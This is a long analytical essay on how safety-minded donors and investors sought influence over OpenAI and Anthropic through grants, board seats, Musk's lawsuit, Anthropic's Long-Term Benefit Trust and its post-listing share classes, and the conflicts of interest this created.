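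One commenter asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders and was hiring everyone it wanted. Another pointed out that OpenAI's $1 billion had only been pledged, so the grant might be a large part of what it could actually spend. Hoffman replied that this would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be helping to expand a lab he believed was increasing the danger.

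Court records have since supported the second commenter. Musk was one of OpenAI's largest donors, but he gave about $38 million in total, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a copy of a January 2026 ruling in his lawsuit against the lab. He paid at most $5 million a quarter, and stopped these quarterly payments in 2017. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half that rate and started in the same year. Its grant probably mattered much more to OpenAI than 3% suggests, which weakens Hoffman's argument about the price but strengthens his worry about expansion.

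### Whether the grant sped OpenAI up

The fullest defence of the grant comes from a now-anonymous commenter in a later online discussion, who referred to the funders as "we". After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, the commenter saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get going without the grant. With less money, the commenter argued, OpenAI would most likely have created its for-profit arm and raised its next round sooner, and the original donors might have given more. The commenter thought the grant might even have slowed OpenAI down slightly. The commenter also said that young companies routinely offer board seats to major backers, and that Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, had treated the seat as a friendly invitation and did not seem to need the money.

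Another participant objected that frontier research depends on luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning. A lab with $30 million has a 26% chance of at least one win, and a further $30 million raises that to 45%. For a lab that already has $300 million, the same grant raises the chance only from 95% to 96%. The grant's effect therefore depends on how much OpenAI could otherwise have raised before it had an impressive result.

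The grant's defender answered that investors will pay for smaller milestones, and that OpenAI could have drawn on its founders' pledges. The first point is reasonable, but the second looks weaker now because Musk was withholding his quarterly payments during a quarrel over the lab's future. The grant probably changed OpenAI's pace only a little, since Microsoft was willing to invest $1 billion two years later, but nobody can rule out that it paid for some of the work that persuaded Microsoft.

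The people who joined OpenAI may have mattered more than the grant money. In a separate discussion, a commenter estimated that staff with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. The commenter did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked there, and still thought it was good overall because the board seat made OpenAI easier to influence. But if the grant encouraged even a few such people to join, it sped up AI in the way Hoffman had feared.

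Karnofsky later told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. He did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, and called the question "highly debatable".

The benefits are even harder to measure. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask each year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. One forum commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that it had led to positive changes, which a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing. Outsiders cannot find out what the reported changes were, what Karnofsky argued for in board meetings, or whether OpenAI would have done the same without him.

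Some supporters pointed to OpenAI's public promise in July 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on alignment over the next four years. One commenter took this as proof that the grant had paid off. Another replied that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, 20% of its 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027. Karnofsky had also left the board two years before the promise, so the promise is weak evidence for what his seat achieved.

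### From Karnofsky to Toner

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could pay investors a limited return. It moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new company. The non-profit's board, which then included Karnofsky, kept control, but the non-profit would receive the remaining profits only after investors had earned more than $250 billion.

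That July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. It became the sole supplier of cloud computing to both parts of OpenAI and got an exclusive licence to sell one model for a year. By then Open Philanthropy could have withheld at most about $10 million, the last of its three annual payments and 1% of Microsoft's investment. Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total to more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant.

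Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. He endorsed Helen Toner as his replacement. Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. The grant announcement promised a seat to Karnofsky by name and did not mention a successor. Forum commenters later said that, as they understood it, Open Philanthropy had no formal claim to a seat once he left. It had no voting agreement like a venture investor's, so it had to rely on the remaining directors. Toner's duty was to OpenAI and its mission, even if Open Philanthropy wanted something else.

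### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Toner gave many of their reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024, and the jury in Musk's lawsuit heard testimony from her and other former directors in 2026.

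Toner testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the launch, which had gone ahead "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Directors may be entitled to see any company document, but they can't ask for a product's safety tests if they don't know the product exists.

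*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an online report on the trial, describes McCauley's testimony that Altman had not been open enough with the board about possible conflicts of interest. She said he had falsely told another director that she wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. She also said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers did not think a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review.

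These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had dismissed Altman and then lost their own seats, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But they agree about ChatGPT, and their evidence on that point is probably right. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

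Legally, the board could remove Altman without a vote from the staff, the investors or Microsoft, but OpenAI needed all three to operate. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for Altman's return. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with valuable models and few people to run them, and Altman could have continued his work at Microsoft with no non-profit board above him. Within five days, the directors agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

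Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had not known about the dismissal in advance, Courthouse News reported. He also said the directors never gave Microsoft a clear explanation. Microsoft then suggested 13 or 14 people for the new board, according to The American Bazaar, but none of its preferred candidates got a seat at first.

Microsoft did, however, take part in the discussion. GeekWire reported that Nadella, two other Microsoft executives and Altman considered possible directors in a group text. When somebody suggested Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, Microsoft's technology chief replied "strong, strong no". Altman and the company that supplied his computers were thus discussing who should supervise him. Microsoft also had a good deal to lose, as Nadella testified that it had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" (GeekWire).

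The directors might have kept more support if they had told the staff in November 2023 what they later said in public. They gave employees one vague phrase and no evidence, while Altman could speak to everyone. One forum commenter criticised them for not warning Altman or letting him respond, and also criticised the earlier decision to fund him in exchange for a board seat. Better tactics might have won over some staff, but they would not have reduced OpenAI's need for Microsoft's computers. Tallinn said afterwards that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them.

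### What Musk could enforce in court

A donor who loses influence inside a charity may still try to sue it, as Musk did with OpenAI. He co-chaired OpenAI from its founding until he resigned from the board in February 2018. In 2017 the founders had discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which he would have held a majority interest and appointed four of twelve directors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk told the jury that his majority was meant to shrink quickly. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Musk had demanded control and stopped paying when they refused.

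During those talks, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the non-profit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit, and Brockman sent similar assurances. But Brockman wrote in his private notes that November that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit form, and that if they adopted one three months later, any promise to stay a non-profit would have been "a lie". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]".

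In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, responded, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Open Philanthropy was one of those donors, and having Karnofsky on the board gave it a much better chance of finding out than a donor without a seat.

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, when he already owned a competing lab, xAI. He wanted the court to change OpenAI's structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and award damages that he said should go to the non-profit (Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI answered that it had spent his money exactly as he intended.

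OpenAI also argued that a donor could not bring such a case, and many lawyers had doubted that one could. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a non-profit from becoming a for-profit company. But in January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that under California law somebody who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it, as the state's attorney general can. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a court let a donor who had endowed a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, sue over the university's failure to appoint a qualified person. Musk had donated through intermediary funds that legally owned the money, but she ruled that he could still sue.

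Under this law, whether a gift creates a trust can depend on its wording. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates one, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI stay a non-profit and share its technology openly. OpenAI said he had attached none, and the judge left the question for trial. Open Philanthropy described its own grant as general support, so it would have had a weaker case than Musk unless its written agreement contained more specific conditions.

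The trial lasted three weeks, but the jury never reached that question. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim for breach of charitable trust, so it failed if he knew, or should have known, the relevant facts before August 2021. He said he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested its $10 billion.

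The jury had good grounds for its answer. Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But no evidence showed that Altman had told Musk how high the limit on profits was or that nearly all the assets had left the non-profit. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and said substantial evidence supported it (WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk would appeal.

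The case therefore left open whether OpenAI had broken its promises, but it showed how hard it is for a donor to enforce them. A former co-chair, rich enough to pay for years of litigation, lost because he waited too long to sue. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* takes the case as a sign that private individuals are poorly placed to police non-profits. Musk had also become a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers used this to question his motives. A donor could avoid some of his difficulties with a signed agreement that names the purpose of the gift and lists the changes that would break it. The agreement could also send the unspent money to another charity if one of those changes occurred. The donor would then have to sue at the first signs of a breach.

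### The foundation's powers since 2025

Public officials got more from OpenAI than Musk did. OpenAI had planned to free its business from the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received shares worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft got 27% of the company (The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*).

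The foundation held 26% of OpenAI in July 2026, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) puts the company's valuation that June at about $852 billion, which would make a 26% stake worth about $222 billion. The foundation's power comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". If OpenAI sells new shares when it lists, the sale will shrink the foundation's 26% stake without reducing its Class N rights.

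This protection, which DeepMind's founders never got from Google, has two weaknesses. The company's charter does not define safety and security decisions, so the foundation and the company could disagree about whether releasing a new model counts as one. The foundation's directors may also lack independence. At the time of the restructuring, almost all of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control. The directors choose their own successors, and neither Open Philanthropy's grant nor Musk's gifts gave the donor any say in the choice.

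## Investing early and watching from the board table: Anthropic

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI while Holden Karnofsky sat on its board, and Tallinn met Amodei regularly during that time. When Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving to start his own company, he got in touch immediately. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Amodei and his co-founders left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Anthropic's first investors arrived while the founders were still working out who should control the company. That gave them a better chance of influencing the decision than DeepMind's investors, who had no known part in the safety terms of its sale, or Open Philanthropy, which joined OpenAI's board more than a year after the lab opened.

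### The first two rounds

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in 2021. Moskovitz, Schmidt and James McClave joined him, along with the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit now called Polaris Ventures. In Anthropic's announcement, Amodei welcomed investors who supported the company's mission and said he expected to focus on research for now. The company planned to make large models more reliable, build tools for understanding them, and use more human feedback in developing them. Anthropic had nothing to sell yet, so it needed investors who would not press for revenue. Tallinn believed the founders wanted to keep the profit motive of venture capital out of their early strategy.

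The Series A documents also provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, later renamed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would start electing directors in 2023. Everyone who invested in the round therefore accepted that people with no financial interest in Anthropic would later choose part of its board. There is no evidence of whether Tallinn or Moskovitz asked for this or the founders proposed it. Later investors also accepted the trust, so the founders may not have needed investors who were worried about AI safety to get it.

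Tallinn had sat on DeepMind's board, but at Anthropic he argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser joined the board but had left by October 2026. Tallinn and Moskovitz became board observers. This arrangement gave Tallinn an ally with a vote and left him free of a director's duties to the company, though Muehlhauser owed his own duties to Anthropic, not to Tallinn.

FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic's $580 million Series B in 2022. That was 71% of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. The stake came to roughly 8% of the company, but the shares carried no vote. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold shares to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

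A bankrupt investor's estate has to raise money for creditors, so it cannot sell shares at a discount to a buyer who worries about AI. Displacement, which means keeping shares away from less concerned investors, therefore works only as long as the worried investor can hold on to them. FTX's shares in Anthropic had no votes, so the founders lost little control when FTX failed and its estate sold them. If the shares had carried votes, selling them to repay creditors could have affected who voted on the future of an AI lab.

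### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 as "a different kind of stockholder" and gave two reasons. Although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, under ordinary company law only shareholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. And someone harmed by a dangerous AI system may never have dealt with its developer, unlike customers, who can bargain over what they pay.

The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they explain that the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It would elect a majority within four years in any event.

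Anthropic also created a board seat for a director elected by investors in the Series C and later rounds. According to the company, the Series A shares that Tallinn and Moskovitz had bought gave them no vote for that seat.

The trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so it serves a stated purpose rather than managing money for particular people, as most trusts do. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings.

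The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees therefore have better access than investors with standard information rights, so a funder who mainly wanted to see safety tests would be better placed as a trustee, though trustees cannot own shares.

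Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US

Trustees serve one-year terms, and current trustees elect new ones after consulting the company. Shareholders have no vote on appointments. In January 2026 the trustees chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Bahl and Robinson left, according to Anthropic (2026).

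Morley and his colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers under the original arrangement. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. Until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make the change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this route a "failsafe" in case the experiment goes wrong, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

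Shareholders who together have owned enough of Anthropic for long enough can also enforce the trust, so early investors might have been able to sue the trustees if they thought the trustees were neglecting their purpose.

### Criticism of the trust

One complaint is that the trust took too long to acquire its power. Its first appointee, Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, joined the board in 2024. The trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors only in February 2026, about five years after the Series A. This was within the promised four years from 2023, but Anthropic grew from a small research company into one of the leading labs while other shareholders still elected most of the board.

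*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that Kreps resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. The six remaining directors were three trust appointees, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If they had split evenly, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie as chief executive, unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, then, the trust's appointees did not have a majority of the votes, even though the trust had the right to fill a majority of the seats.

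loops also found a rule in earlier versions of Anthropic's charter that required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve certain decisions. Three directors out of five are only 60%. Even with its planned majority, the trust could not have got such a decision approved without help from a director whom somebody else had elected. A confidential agreement listed the decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered. Anthropic had removed the rule by October 2026.

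The trust's choice of directors has disappointed some people who hoped for specialists in AI safety. Anthropic introduced Kreps as someone with experience building successful technology companies. The trust next appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic quoted Shah praising Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society.

Chris Liddell, who joined the board in February 2026, had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and had worked in the White House during Donald Trump's first term, according to Anthropic (2026). The trust also appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic pointed to his record of getting more than 35 new medicines developed and approved in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is useful for deciding when a risky product is ready, but unlike Muehlhauser,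 none of the four had made a career of studying the dangers of AI.

The trustees have changed in a similar way. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled. The trustees were Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Christiano and Cuéllar had left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looked like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

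A more basic objection is that shareholders could overrule the trustees. Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Some critics had feared that Amazon and Google would use this power. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, replied that the two companies could not, because they held no voting shares and would not count towards a supermajority. The same applied to the Series B shares that FTX had bought.

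Israel's reply addresses the concern about Amazon and Google, but it also means that fewer people would have to agree to a change. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders could overrule the trust if employees supported them. Employees might do so, since OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman when the board tried to dismiss him. The trust is therefore safer from commercial investors than its critics feared, but more exposed to the company's leaders, whom it is meant to supervise.

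The argument was harder to settle because when loops wrote in October 2026, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that the trust had signed. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so loops inferred that the trust agreement must provide one.

Anthropic has generally answered that the trust is an experiment, which it was "not yet ready to hold … out as an example" to other companies. It argued that it needed a way to correct mistakes in a new kind of structure, and that a young company often works best when few people have to agree. It also expected the trustees to concentrate on rare, extreme decisions rather than everyday business. They would, for example, make sure the company's leaders tested a model for catastrophic risks and did not simply rush to be first.

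Those are sensible reasons for starting slowly. But the trustees could hardly have influenced Anthropic's choice to build leading models and take on large investors, because the company made that choice before they controlled the board.

### The shares after the listing

Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026, after selling the public 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic After the IPO*, an analysis of the final prospectus, puts the two sales at nearly $120 billion, more than 900 times the Series A (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic keeps about $117 billion of this, and most of the rest went to existing shareholders who sold.

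Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the sale closed, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
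| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single share gives them a majority in the general vote, which elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder proposals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the company's warning that Class A shareholders will usually have no effect on the result. Before the listing, the holders of voting preferred shares had their own board seat, to which they had elected Razavi. Afterwards, they had to compete in the general vote.

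The founders vote their special share as a group. If most of them cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. New share issues cannot dilute it, and it lasts until fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to their company for 90 days. When the share ends, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only about a third of them in any year. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

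The trust's right to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so its committee for nominating directors does not have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, so Amodei, one of the founders, learns in advance who will help choose most of the board.

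After the listing and private sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from the last shares sold to the public. Their combined 28% gave them no say in the general vote, but both can still put pressure on Anthropic because they supply its computing power. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to influence Anthropic's decisions.

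### What an early investor can still vote on

Suppose an early investor owns 1% of Anthropic, all in Class A shares. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold about 33% of the company in Class N shares. Class A is therefore at most about 67% of the company, and the investor's share of the general vote is

1 ÷ 67 × 49.9% = 0.74%

The investor has no vote on the trust's four directors. The non-voting shares slightly raise the investor's share of the general vote, which would be only 0.5% without them. But Class N shares generally turn into Class A when sold to an unconnected buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake this way, Class A would grow to about 82% of the company and the investor's vote would shrink to 0.61%, while the founders would keep their 50.1%.

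The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which add roughly seven percentage points to their vote. Even if every other shareholder wanted Anthropic to slow down, the founders could outvote them by about 57% to 43%. In Broccardo and colleagues' economic model of shareholder "voice", a company cleans up when a majority of its shareholders care even slightly about others. At Anthropic, that majority would have to include most of the founders.

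If the founders were deadlocked, the special share would follow the Class A votes, doubling an early investor's voting weight to about 1.5%. This could matter if the founders disagreed about a shareholder proposal on safety and the investor had already persuaded others to support it.

Tallinn and Moskovitz never held a majority, even before the listing. They could have asked in 2021 for a separate vote on a few important decisions, or for a charter rule requiring outside safety tests. Neither has mentioned such a right in his known public statements, including when asking Anthropic to slow down.

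### What the investors asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. Musk signed it, but Anthropic and the other labs Tallinn had funded did not. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Anthropic added that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate" ways of making AI safer.

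"Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained of a "dissonance" between the labs' private worries and their public reluctance to act on them. By then he thought the best thing governments could do was limit the computing power used for training.

Signing the letter would not have committed Anthropic to a pause, so its refusal was a modest disappointment in practice. But it showed how little Tallinn could rely on his position to influence the company. He had led its first funding round and had an observer's seat on its board, yet he could not get it to sign a letter from an institute he had helped found.

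Moskovitz was disappointed for a different reason. After talking to Amodei, he reportedly believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models that matched the best available so that it could study them, but would not push rivals to go faster. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors' models. Some employees later said that holding back had been a rough strategy and never a promise. Either Amodei was unclear or Moskovitz read too much into what he said, and a written clause would have revealed the misunderstanding before Moskovitz invested.

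Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2023, a set of rules for testing and protecting increasingly capable models, committed the company to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Later versions omitted this commitment, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promises to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

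The trust gained its board majority in the same month. It could have removed its directors if it thought they had made a serious mistake, but Hastings and Liddell were still on the board in October. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, or privately advised against it and then accepted the result. Either way, the trust, the company's main safeguard, did not preserve the promise that mattered most to investors who wanted the company to be able to stop.

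Anthropic now holds that pausing on its own would do little good because its competitors would carry on. Tallinn similarly believes that somebody else would have funded the lab if he had refused. A worried investor who accepts this argument for himself is in a weak position to object when the company uses it.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz publicly asked the company and its rivals to slow down. He had already raised this concern in several social media posts, according to the New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine quoted. Anthropic had signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. Slowing down was far more expensive than it would have been in 2021, because Anthropic had to pay for much of this equipment whether or not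 it trained new models.

In December, Tallinn went further and called for a halt to training. He told the BBC that AI was improving exponentially because it was helping to build more AI, and said "that process needs to stop", as Dina reported. He welcomed the Trump administration's recent decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction. That decision restrained Anthropic more than Tallinn could as its first lead investor, although the government owned no shares in the company.

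These public requests may understate the investors' influence. The investors were asking Anthropic to make large sacrifices, and board observers usually raise smaller matters in private, where confidentiality rules prevent anyone from reporting success. Moskovitz or Tallinn may have got a dangerous experiment cancelled or a test improved. But they would have had less reason to make requests publicly if they could get what they wanted in the boardroom, so they probably had little influence over the pace of development.

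### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders argue that they cannot do effective safety research without building frontier models, the most advanced available. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and a method that controls a small model may fail on a large one. Frontier models are expensive, so the company needs customers. Commercial success also gives it a chance to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and buyers.

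Tallinn has credited Anthropic with several results of this approach. He singled out Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down principles and train a model to use them to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 he also said that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns, and he noted that the company had supported the idea of government oversight.

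The delay in releasing Claude is probably the best example of Anthropic giving something up for the sake of caution. It had trained the first version by the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but used it at first for safety research. Anthropic could have had the first famous chatbot, and the customers and investment that followed. The company described this decision publicly, so Tallinn did not need an observer's seat to learn about it. There is no evidence that he or Moskovitz asked for the delay.

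Anthropic's record on government oversight is more mixed. In 2024 it asked for many changes to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, and got most of them. One was to limit the state's power to sue a developer before any serious harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then wrote favourably about the amended bill without formally supporting it. Critics thought the changes had removed the bill's most useful part, while Anthropic argued that the field was too young for the state to enforce detailed rules.

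A lab can study advanced systems without being the first to build them, and each new frontier model gives competitors a reason to speed up. This weakens the argument for staying at the frontier, however good the lab's safety research is. If Anthropic stayed a few months behind the leaders, its researchers could study almost the same dangers. But customers might leave for better models, and the company could lose the money that pays for the research. How far behind it could safely fall depends on how much its customers care about having the best model, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

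The company's plans have also moved further from what its early investors want. Tallinn wants to stop the use of AI to develop better AI. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that this process, "closing the loop", is Anthropic's central business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Anthropic did respond that December to a proposal for limiting it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity and other measures. Perplexity is closely related to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and agreed that the measure was useful. Developers can check it early, and it has remained informative while other tests have stopped being useful.

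Kaplan objected to using it as the only limit. It does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as coding through trial and error. A lab could also make a model's score look worse without weakening the model. And labs that reached the limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the riskier way to make models more capable.

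These are good objections to a limit based on one number. They do not apply to the halt Tallinn requested the same week, because reinforcement learning is a form of training and would stop too.

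## Handling the conflict of interest and the profits

Tallinn would probably have lost billions of dollars if governments had granted the halt to training he asked for in December 2026. One estimate around the time of the listing put his stake in Anthropic at about $18 billion. A 20% fall in the share price would cost him $3.6 billion, about 70 times the $51 million in grants that his donations funded in 2024. Some of the research he funds could contribute to such a fall, for example by showing that a model is dangerous or persuading a government to limit training.

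A funder of AI safety research who owns part of a lab has a conflict of interest if the research could change the lab's value. The conflict exists even if the funder never acts on it, and outsiders cannot see a funder's motives. Tallinn has spoken against his own financial interest, and someone who expects human extinction within a few years has little reason to want more money, but most donors say much less about their motives.

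A single research paper is unlikely to move a lab's share price much. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed their first day at about $97 and fell to $85 the next afternoon, while technology shares in general were falling. Shareholders face a stronger temptation on policy, because a law that stopped labs from training new models could wipe out much of their wealth.

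### Who could be swayed

The funder could turn down projects likely to embarrass the lab, and might sincerely think the criticism unfair because he knows the founders. Grant officers may own no shares, but if their employer's wealth is in Anthropic, their budget grows with the share price. Some may also hope to work at the lab one day. Researchers need their next grant, so they may drop a topic without anyone asking them to.

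Researchers at the lab have the most direct conflict, since many own its shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question may screen out a few people who care mainly about money, but anyone who wants the job can guess the preferred answer.

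A funder who owned Anthropic shares could favor the company without paying for praise of it. The funder could pay for harsh, accurate research on OpenAI and none on Anthropic, or support rules that Anthropic already met and its rivals did not. To detect such bias, an outsider has to compare how the same researchers treat different labs. Suppose ten teams run the same safety test on Claude and on a rival's model, and five of the teams depend on Anthropic shareholders for funding. If all ten agree about the rival but those five rate Claude as safer than the others do, the funding is a likely explanation. Existing studies of funder influence do not make this comparison.

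### Giving the shares to a nonprofit

Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025. In a New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine quoted, their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they did this so they would not personally profit from selling the stock. He declined to name the nonprofit.

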